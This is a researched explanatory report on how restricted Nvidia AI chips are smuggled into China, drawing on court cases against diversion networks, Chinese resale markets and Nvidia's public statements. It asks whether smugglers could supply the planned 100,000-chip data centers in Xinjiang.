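# Smuggling of restricted AI chips and whether it can supply a large data center

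## The restricted chips, the rules and the Xinjiang plan

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. Since October 2022, anyone shipping the most powerful of these chips to China has needed a license from the US Commerce Department. The chips still reach Chinese universities, companies and data centers through front companies that buy for hidden customers, small resellers, and server orders diverted from their declared route. Few people who follow this trade doubt that it exists, but they disagree about its size. A plan for a group of data centers in the deserts of western China raised the question of whether smugglers could supply the roughly 100,000 chips that such a site needs.

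### Chips, servers and the H100-equivalent

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes many small calculations that can run side by side. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI work is multiplying grids of numbers, and that a GPU's parallel design suits this better than an ordinary processor does. Since 2017 Nvidia has also built in special circuits, called Tensor Cores, that do only this multiplication. Its data center chips carry their own very fast memory so that they spend less time waiting for data.

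The relevant chips come from two Nvidia generations, Hopper and the newer Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a weakened version made for China. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300.

These chips are usually sold in servers that hold eight of them on one board, joined by links that let each chip exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the others. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the fans and other parts. A data center connects hundreds or thousands of these servers with switches and cables. US controls also cover that networking hardware, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. A buyer of smuggled servers may therefore need smuggled switches too.

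Because the chips differ so much in computing power, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing capacity, defines a chip's H100e as the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do. The table applies this measure to a facility of 100,000 H100e. The A100 and B200 figures are calculated from Epoch AI's conversions, and the H20 figure from chip speeds listed by Tom's Hardware, a technology news site.

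| Chip | Approximate H100e per chip | Eight-chip servers for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 84,000 |
| A100 (the generation before Hopper) | 0.32 | 40,000 |
| H100 or H200 | 1 | 12,500 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5,000 |

A smuggler with access to Blackwell servers thus has to move well under half as many servers as one who smuggles Hoppers, for the same computing power. But the unit measures only arithmetic, not memory, and the H20 has slightly more memory than the H100, and faster memory too. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs, so for that use an H20 is worth more than 0.15 of an H100.

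### From Nvidia to a data center

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia then sells them to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte, which build them into servers. A server maker may sell the servers to the company that will run them, to a reseller, or to a cloud company that rents out computing time. Some cloud companies also buy directly from Nvidia. The servers are finally installed in a data center, and when an order includes thousands of chips, Nvidia's specialists usually help make them work well together.

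US law bars Nvidia and its partners from selling restricted chips to China, including through third parties. But each seller along the chain relies on what the buyer says about itself and about where the servers will go. A server maker in California can legally ship to a cloud company in a permitted country in Southeast Asia. Diversion occurs when that company, or someone it sells to, sends the servers on to China. Until that last step, the chips have moved through an ordinary supply chain.

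### What the rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, issued the first broad limits in October 2022. They covered all chips above certain technical thresholds, including the A100 and the H100. In October 2023, BIS tightened the thresholds and extended the rules to more chips and countries. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits, and for a while it could sell that chip in China without a license. In April 2025, the Commerce Department started requiring a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

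The rules then loosened. Washington lifted the H20 limit in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Donald Trump moved to allow licensed exports of the H200, a chip far stronger than any Nvidia could then legally ship to China, though Blackwell chips remained restricted. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the updated rules shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

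All of this concerns hardware that physically enters China. A Chinese company that rented the same chips in a data center abroad generally broke no US rule, at least until a regulation restricted such rentals in November 2026.

Buying and selling restricted chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, so the offense lies mainly with whoever exports them to China without a license, from the United States or a third country. In a review carried by Taipei Times (2024), Reuters reporters went through hundreds of Chinese tender documents and found ten buyers that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips in about the first three months after the wider embargo took effect in November 2023. The chips came inside Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers, and the 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers.

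Chinese institutions have made such purchases openly. C4ADS (2026) counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. One state institute awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. These amounts are tiny, though C4ADS counted only chips named outright in available documents. The open purchases explain why companies in the Xinjiang plan named banned American chips in papers they filed with their own government, since Chinese law gave them little reason not to.

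### The plan for Xinjiang and Qinghai

The plan became widely known in July 2025 through Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, an analysis of investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang, China's far western region, and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data center projects. The companies planned to install more than 115,000 H100 and H200 chips in total. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays the numbers as over 14,000 servers, with about 70% of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, in one place in Yiwu, a remote county near the city of Hami.

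Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 bought from a server maker costs about $25,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost close to $2.9 billion, before any smuggler's markup.

In Bloomberg's podcast *China's Plans to Make AI a Utility* (2025), Andy Lin, who led the data work, said American technology companies treated 100,000 Nvidia chips in one place as enough to develop a state-of-the-art model. The American company xAI had trained its Grok 3 model on about that many H100s. Far larger sites exist now, but the plan is still big by Chinese standards. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centers updated in November 2026, puts that operating site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100e, almost exactly the total in the Yiwu filings.

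Sources disagree on whether Yiwu would hold one data center or many. Tom's Hardware describes a single state-owned data center, while Bloomberg describes a compound, set up by the local government, that contains most of the separate projects. Bloomberg's description fits the filings better, since they come from different companies with their own customers. Nyocor, a partly state-owned energy firm from Tianjin, planned 625 H100 servers, or 5,000 chips. According to The Decoder, its first phase was to be 250 servers, for lease to Infinigence AI, a company that wants to sell computing power the way a utility sells water. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that another large investor in Yiwu intended to spend about 5 billion yuan over 2025 and 2026, and that one of its employees said DeepSeek and other Chinese AI start-ups had shown interest.

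The documents do not explain how anyone would get the chips. The companies had no legal way to buy them when they filed the documents, because a purchase required US licenses and the US government had issued none. The companies, local officials and the central government declined to comment. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had collected 115,000 banned chips or could do so, and people close to US investigations told its reporters they knew of no network able to deliver so many to one location. On the podcast, the host acknowledged that the plan "could all be aspirational".

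Local governments in Xinjiang were competing for investment, and offered cheap land, operating subsidies and a 20% discount on electricity. These incentives gave companies a motive to file impressive plans before working out how to get the hardware. The approvals show only what companies told officials they would buy, so they aren't evidence that the companies had bought it.

Bloomberg's James Mayger did, however, find construction under way at the coordinates in the filings, a three-and-a-half-hour drive into the mountains from Hami. The buildings there were large, almost windowless and three to five stories tall. Eight data center operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. By June 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply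 AI computing.

Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, had ambitions similar to Yiwu's. A later Reuters review, republished as LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, found a June 2025 tender there for a hub with more than 8,000 H200s. The tender also listed 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C, the strongest Chinese chip at the time, so at least some planners were not relying entirely on Nvidia.

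### Yiwu in 2026

Chinese state media have since reported quite freely on the site, and their reports show a real computing hub much smaller than the one described in the filings. The compound appears to be what officials call the Hami (Yiwu) computing innovation zone. 于, a reporter for the *Xinjiang Daily*, wrote that 17 computing companies had moved in by the end of January 2026. They had 7,500 P in use and were connecting another 14,500 P. The zone's main building, the Tianshan Smart Valley cluster, had a planned capacity of more than 60,000 P.

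"P" stands for petaflops, a million billion operations a second. The report doesn't specify whether its figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 delivers about 2 P, or 16-bit, in which it delivers about 1 P. The 7,500 P in use therefore equals roughly 3,800 to 7,600 H100s, less than a tenth of the 80,500 in the plan. Even the full 60,000 P would equal fewer than 80,500.

Figures for the whole region support the same conclusion. 热米娜 (2026), in *数字丝路 乘“数”而上*, an article in the newspaper of China's statistics bureau, put all of Xinjiang's AI computing at close to 30,000 P at the end of June 2026. That is equivalent to at most 30,000 H100s, and some of it certainly runs on Chinese chips. I would not rely heavily on these counts.

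Chinese government statements from 2025 listed a single data center of 24,000 P in Xinjiang. This is hard to reconcile with the later totals, and an operator with banned hardware might leave it out of the count.

Building continues in Xinjiang, where the state telecom company China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud broke ground on a new computing center in Yiwu on September 9, 2026 (赵 and 朱, 2026, *疆算入渝”算力交付暨中国移动-阿里云智算中心项目开工活动在新疆哈密举行 袁家军陈小江陈新武出席*, *Chongqing Daily*). In May, Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) described a room with hundreds of servers running in the Tianshan Smart Valley cluster, and included a local official's complaint that the trained staff needed for the machines had not arrived. Xinhua also reported that Huawei and other Chinese chips now run at scale across the northwest.

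None of these reports identifies the chips inside the Yiwu buildings. No public evidence shows that the 80,500 Hoppers arrived, though some may have. Even a confirmed sighting of an H200 in Yiwu would be weaker evidence of smuggling now than in 2025, because the chip could have been imported under a license.

### What a smuggled facility would require

The Xinjiang plan raises several questions with different answers. One is whether smugglers can bring in about 100,000 advanced chips in total, regardless of how long it takes or who buys them. Assembling the chips into a large data center is harder, because chips scattered among hundreds of universities and start-ups can't serve as one. Someone has to gather thousands of matching servers at one site, network them, and get the system working without Nvidia's help.

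Secrecy matters both for the flow of chips through other countries and for the data center itself, which needs land, power and cooling on a scale that is hard to hide. Yiwu's backers advertised it, so its existence was never secret, but nobody outside knows what is in the racks. Because chips fail and newer generations overtake them, a data center also needs a supply line that survives arrests and rule changes for years after the first delivery if it is to stay useful.

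## How diversion networks move chips to Chinese buyers

The companies that filed plans in Xinjiang did not explain how they would get American chips, but US court records describe several networks that brought such chips to China. These networks share most of their parts. A customer in China pays, often through companies in other countries. A front company buys servers in its own name and tells the seller they are for a permitted user. Someone misstates the goods or their destination on the shipping papers, and a freight company carries the servers to a country the exporter can ship to without a license. From there they go to Hong Kong or mainland China, where a broker may resell them to whoever installs them.

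Much of this account rests on accusations in complaints and indictments, which set out what investigators believe they can prove, while a plea agreement contains what a defendant has admitted. In the Hao Global case in Texas, one man has pleaded guilty to buying and exporting the chips, and two others deny charges that they helped to disguise or recover some of them.

### The Hao Global network

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in the Houston suburbs in 2014. The local outlet Covering Katy News reported that the company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu, operating out of a vacant office suite, began buying AI chips. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said at a news conference that the company had virtually no assets of its own, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*. Its money came from customers, and the Justice Department's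 *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

The Wire China, a business magazine, traced the purchases using Hsu's plea agreement. In October 2024, Hsu ordered 60 eight-chip H100 baseboards from the server maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore. The trip took a few weeks and met little resistance. Lenovo, which prosecutors have not accused of taking part, described the deal as an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who had lied about his identity.

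Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired him $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a much larger order, worth $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Agents from BIS stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February. (Covering Katy News gives the number as 32 chips, but 32 boards, or 256 chips, fits the size of the order better.)

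The network then changed its route. Investigators allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT business in New York, used a group chat with 20 to 30 members to run a relabeling operation in warehouses around the city. Workers covered Nvidia's labels with the name "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand, and the shipping papers described the chips as adapters. Investigators counted five deliveries to these warehouses and believe the relabeled chips went to Canada and then to China.

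A tip ended one diversion operation in May 2025. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, describes how an undercover officer watched two men relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse before agents took the goods away. The owners thought the officer had stolen them, and one offered him $1 million for their return, provided inspectors could check the boxes first.

Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data center company, allegedly helped supply the six inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The network wired the $1 million to an account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, waiting BIS agents detained equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 91 H200 baseboards, which hold 728 chips.

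The goods in that warehouse seem to have come through several supply lines. Fox's colleagues found shipping papers from a retailer in Massachusetts and an invoice for 100 H200s that listed an Australian company as the purchaser. A document that circulated in the group's chat after the detention attributed 100 H200 cards to "another owner". It also listed contracts and invoices that the group would have to fill in after the fact to present Yuan's company as the real customer. Yuan doubted the plan because the dates on the papers would not match.

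Agents also followed a separate lot of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, from Yuan's office to another warehouse in New Jersey. After the agents visited, the destination on the shipment's paperwork changed from Germany to Taiwan. BIS detained that lot too.

The buyers here were established businesses. The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website had been set up with an email address from Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specializes in data centers, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary. The parent of Yuan's company has clients including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That does not show that any of those four bought the detained chips, and the published documents do not identify the intended users.

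Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, and the court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. A Houston judge postponed what appears to be their trial in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

### How much of the $160 million arrived

Hsu bought or tried to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s, worth $160 million in total. News reports often describe that whole amount as smuggled, but prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News, and Ganjei said that law enforcement had kept roughly another $100 million from leaving the country.

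Other figures in the case fit this split. Hsu paid his supplier a total of $53 million, and Fox puts the chips he bought from that supplier at $60 million or more. At the price in the order, the boards stopped in Atlanta would have cost about $6 million, which leaves a little over $50 million for the rest. Much of the $100 million was therefore probably for orders that Lenovo never delivered, rather than for chips that agents intercepted before export.

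The Justice Department's announcement contains two other sums of about $50 million, which are easy to confuse with the value of the chips that arrived. One is money wired from China, and the other is the value of the Nvidia equipment and cash the government seized in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

Hsu agreed to pay about $23,000 a chip. At that price, $50 million is about 2,200 chips, delivered over roughly eight months.

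### Other fronts and other routes

Janford Realtor, a Florida company, allegedly bought chips from a supplier who was in on the scheme, whereas Hao Global had to deceive its supplier. Prosecutors say Janford never took part in a real estate transaction and existed to buy chips for export. The accused supplier owned an electronics company in Alabama, and Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. If the indictment is right, the distributor's checks could not have stopped the sale, because its owner was part of the conspiracy.

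According to the Justice Department, the Janford group exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Together they have only about as much computing power as 130 H100s. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group had received more than $3.89 million from China. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the route ran through Malaysia and Thailand.

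ALX Solutions, in the Los Angeles suburb of El Monte, opened shortly after the 2022 controls took effect. Its operators, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, allegedly exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars between October 2022 and July 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received payments for the goods from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, but none from the freight companies.

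Some of the chips were H100s, Freifeld of Reuters reported, and ALX bought more than 200 of these from Super Micro in about a year. In what appears to be the same case, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2026 (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026) and was sentenced in June to a year and a day (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

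The newest American case is also the largest of this group. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. No court has tested these allegations.

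Earthmade was an active computer reseller with a catalog of servers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, dates the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024 and reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024.

The best-documented transaction in the indictment involved 27 H100 servers, which Lui allegedly bought for about $7.6 million and shipped to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

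At the same price per server as those 27, $300 million would have bought more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 H100s. This estimate is rough because the goods included older A100s as well. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for chips that prove their location over a 5G network, says the goods also included RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, which Nvidia makes mainly for gaming computers.

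Southeast Asia recurs in these cases because the United States required no license to send the chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so an exporter who lied about the final customer could ship with papers that looked valid. The Justice Department's March 2026 announcement, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, describes another plan to route chips through Thailand, this time chips worth millions of dollars from a California hardware company.

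That gap may be closing. The Commerce Department said on November 16, 2026, that shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Authorities in the transit countries have also brought cases. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would ultimately receive their servers. The case involved about $390 million of equipment from Dell and Super Micro, which companies in Singapore had sent on to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said at the time that the government did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Because the alleged crime is deceiving the suppliers, prosecutors can win without proving that any chips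 reached China. The case is therefore weaker evidence about Chinese supply than Hsu's, even though it involves a larger sum.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Blackwell B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips.

### The market inside China

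Some chips go to a customer who ordered them before they left the United States. Others enter a resale market, where the final buyer may know little about how they arrived.

In a 2024 investigation, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many said they could obtain dozens of chips a month. On a smaller scale, a Chinese student carried six chips home from Singapore in his luggage.

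The New York Times found larger orders in Shenzhen, where one vendor described customers who wanted 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another businessman said he had sent servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and he showed reporters messages about a $103 million delivery.

These accounts come mostly from sellers, who have reason to exaggerate their stock, and several may have advertised the same chips. The little-known retailers in the Chinese tenders that Reuters reviewed also suggest a scattered market. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists. He described legitimate trading companies that notice how profitable the chips are and begin to resell them. Such a market is easy to enter, so one arrest removes only a small part of it.

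In July 2025, the Financial Times reported a much larger flow, estimating that Nvidia chips worth more than $1 billion had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that spring. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Its estimate is now widely cited, including by Rajaraman and colleagues. But it covers the whole market, so it does not show that any single buyer could obtain a billion dollars' worth.

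The most sought-after chip in that investigation was the B200. A server with eight of them sold for 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), roughly 50% more than in the United States. The $1 billion also covered Hopper chips, but it would have bought a little over 2,000 of these B200 servers if spent on them alone.

The $103 million delivery in Shenzhen suggests a similar markup. The price was up to $51,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. That is as much as 46% more than the roughly $35,000 a chip that Earthmade allegedly paid for complete H100 servers in the United States. On a B200 server, a markup of this size leaves about $150,000 for the front company, freight forwarders and resellers to divide. The markup also explains why the group in New Jersey would pay $1 million to recover its goods, since that was only about 3% of their value.

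Smugglers have probably faced pressure to lower Hopper prices since then, because Chinese companies had less reason to buy smuggled H200s once they could hope to buy them under license. Smuggled Blackwell chips face no such legal competition in China, so smugglers' profits now depend more on them.

### What open records miss

Researchers have also looked for smuggled chips, though without a prosecutor's powers. Besides the 56 chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought in six months, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, slightly less than Earthmade allegedly paid for one H100 server.

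The 50 shipments total about a quarter of what Hsu alone is thought to have delivered in eight months. The gap exists largely because C4ADS relied on documents that name the chips. A search of trade data for Nvidia's products would miss Hsu's first delivery, which his papers called "computer servers", and other cargo in the Gatekeeper case that was shipped as adapters or "contactor controllers".

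Chinese purchasing records can miss private purchases. Public bodies publish tenders, but private companies, which are likely to be the largest customers, generally don't have to. Even in the university purchases, C4ADS found the chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts. C4ADS concludes that its counts almost certainly understate the flow. The counts are good evidence that the trade continued into 2026, but almost useless for estimating its size.

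### From dozens of chips to thousands

The table lists what each network is said to have moved. The values are not strictly comparable because some are purchase prices and others are prosecutors' totals for a whole scheme.

| Case | Period | Quantity | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2022–2025 | At least 21 shipments worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged; one guilty plea and sentence in what appears to be this case |
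| Janford Realtor | 2023–2025 | 400 A100s exported; other shipments stopped | Four people charged |
| Hao Global | 2024–2025 | About $50 million delivered, or some 2,200 chips, out of $160 million sought | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| New Jersey warehouse | 2025 | $30.3 million detained | Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | Owner charged |
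| Singapore servers | Before February 2025 | About $390 million sent to Malaysia; final destination unproven | Three people charged |
| Taiwan B300 servers | Indictment in August 2026 | 74 servers, or 592 chips | Nine people charged |

Travelers and market vendors handle a few chips to dozens at a time, which is enough for a university laboratory. A front company with a willing supplier and a freight forwarder can move several hundred at a time, as Janford and ALX allegedly did.

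Networks like Hao Global and Earthmade operate on a larger scale because their customers can finance orders worth tens of millions of dollars. They can deliver a few thousand chips a year. A buyer who wanted 100,000 chips would need about 45 networks that each delivered as many as Hsu's did, or one such network running for about 30 years.

The main limit on how many chips a network can move is how credible its front company looks. A shell company with no assets attracts questions when it orders thousands of servers, and Lenovo had already split Hsu's $55.6 million order into three parts. A company that looks like a real cloud provider can order far more. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that such a buyer ordered $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*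 (2026).

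## Why sceptics say no underground network could fill a large facility

In July 2025, eight months before the Super Micro charges, Bloomberg's reporters asked whether smugglers could supply the Xinjiang data centers. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, the reporters consulted more than a dozen people who had taken part in US government investigations or knew about them, and several others with direct knowledge of China's black market.

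The people familiar with the investigations all told Bloomberg they believed banned chips were in China, but none knew of a network sophisticated enough to obtain more than 100,000 of them and send them to one place. Bloomberg also found no evidence that the smaller numbers already thought to be in China had gone to central sites.

Two senior Biden administration officials put the total number of smuggled chips in China near 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware. If they were right, all of those chips would have filled less than a third of the space planned for Hoppers in Yiwu. The administration left office in January 2025, so the number may describe the trade as it stood around then. The low end of Epoch AI's later estimate for smuggling through 2025, 290,000 H100e, is more than eleven times as high.

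Doubts about supply on this scale were already common when reporters first described the Chinese resale market. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* judged that smugglers brought in too few chips for a tech giant, but enough for small research institutes or start-ups.

### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia focuses more on the difficulty of running a data center. It told Bloomberg that data centers are "massive and complex systems, making smuggling extremely difficult", and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Later that month, after the Financial Times reported the $1 billion flow, a spokesperson called data centers built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'*, 2025).

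A laboratory with a few servers can probably manage without Nvidia's specialists, but Tom's Hardware expects a machine with thousands of chips to lose performance and efficiency without them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the same point to shareholders in June 2026, when he called smuggled data centers a dead end.

The economic argument is that the buyer pays a smuggler's markup and gets no service in return. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) puts the gray-market price of a B300 server in China at roughly $1 million, nearly double the US list price. If that is the usual eight-chip server, 100,000 chips would cost about $12.5 billion, close to half of it markup. The Next Web attributes the high price to the crackdown on smuggling, which fits the sceptics' belief that supply is tight. But some buyers are paying that price,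 so they evidently don't expect to lose money.

### Huang's denials

In May 2025 Huang said in an interview in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*), a much stronger claim than Bloomberg's sources later made. He argued that Nvidia's newest product, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, weighs nearly two tons and so couldn't be slipped into a backpack. He also said that customers know diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying, so they "monitor themselves very carefully".

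That same month Nvidia was in a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that uses its chips and wanted stricter export controls. Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these stories as "tall tales", Fortune reported. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) traces both to real customs cases. In the lobster case, from 2023, Hong Kong officers arrested two people with 70 high-end computer display cards. The baby bump concealed Intel processors, so that case was weak evidence about Nvidia's chips.

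The weight of a cabinet is a poor argument against smuggling because smugglers can buy something smaller. People familiar with one alleged operation said it preferred eight-chip servers to 72-chip cabinets for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. At least one cabinet seems to have reached China anyway, though it is unclear how. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes loan documents from November 2026 in which a Shanghai company offered a 72-chip Blackwell cabinet as collateral.

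The US government had contradicted Huang's denial almost at once. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of BIS, told lawmakers in 2025 that chip smuggling was "a fact," as quoted in Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. His statement is a good answer to Huang but not to Bloomberg's sources, who also believed that banned chips were in China. They disputed only that anyone could supply a site as large as Yiwu.

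### Nvidia's interest in the answer

Nvidia gains if Washington believes that smuggling is minor, because proof of widespread diversion would strengthen the case for tighter controls. About $19 billion of its $216 billion in revenue for fiscal 2026, or 9%, came from China and Hong Kong. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks pointed out in March 2026 that Huang made two such remarks while Nvidia was seeking licenses to sell chips to China (Reuters, republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). Huang also argued against limits on exports of American technology in the Taipei interview.

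Nvidia also has a legal reason for caution. In a letter to the company published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren cited BIS guidance that many export rules depend on what a seller knows. A seller that goes ahead despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as if it had known. Warren asked what records supported the claim of "no evidence", which Huang had repeated in November 2025.

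Nvidia decides whom it services, so its claim that smuggled servers get no support deserves some trust. Its assurances about where chips end up deserve less, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, illustrates. In December 2025 Nvidia said that repeated visits to Megaspeed's sites had found "no evidence of diversion" and that the chips were where they should be, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025).

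But Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. Huang testified a year later that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after inspections of some shipments were blocked (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) dates that decision to the summer of 2025. Huang told the senators he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, and that Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating.

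### The argument as premises

Put together, the doubts of Bloomberg's sources and of Nvidia make an argument with four premises:

1. The smuggling networks that investigators know of are far too small to supply 100,000 chips.
2. Nobody could coordinate enough small networks to make up the difference.
3. A single network placing orders large enough to do the job would attract notice.
4. Chips that arrived anyway would lose their value, because Nvidia would not help to install or repair them.

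If all of these claims hold, a would-be operator cannot build and keep a large facility using smuggled chips, because small deliveries never supply enough of them, large orders end in arrests, and whatever does get built doesn't last.

The smuggling networks known in July 2025 were small enough to support the sceptics. Even the Hao Global ring, which prosecutors announced that December, had sought only about 7,000 chips. The Wire China called this relatively small, since leading AI companies need hundreds of thousands to train their models. But a single new indictment can overturn the premise that known networks are small. The Super Micro charges have already weakened it, because AP reports that at least $510 million of servers were allegedly diverted through one buyer.

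The claim that small networks can't be combined is a reasonable inference, because someone would have to arrange payment, matching hardware and delivery dates with dozens of groups, any of which might be under surveillance. Yet the warehouse in New Jersey held goods from several supply lines, so smugglers do pool their stock, at least in the hundreds of chips. A patient buyer might avoid the coordination by continuing to buy from resellers in Shenzhen and leaving them to find the chips, though he would probably end up with a mix of models that is awkward to run as one machine.

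The claim that large orders attract notice is part fact and part inference. BIS agents stopped Hsu's boards in Atlanta, but court records include only the orders that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to count the ones that went through. A large order also looks odd only if the buyer seems too small for it, and an order for thousands of servers is normal for a cloud company.

Huang's own testimony counts against this premise. He told the Senate in December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. If Nvidia can't follow its chips that far, it can't be confident of spotting a large diversion. The admission is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 assurance that customers watch themselves carefully. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence as well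 (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

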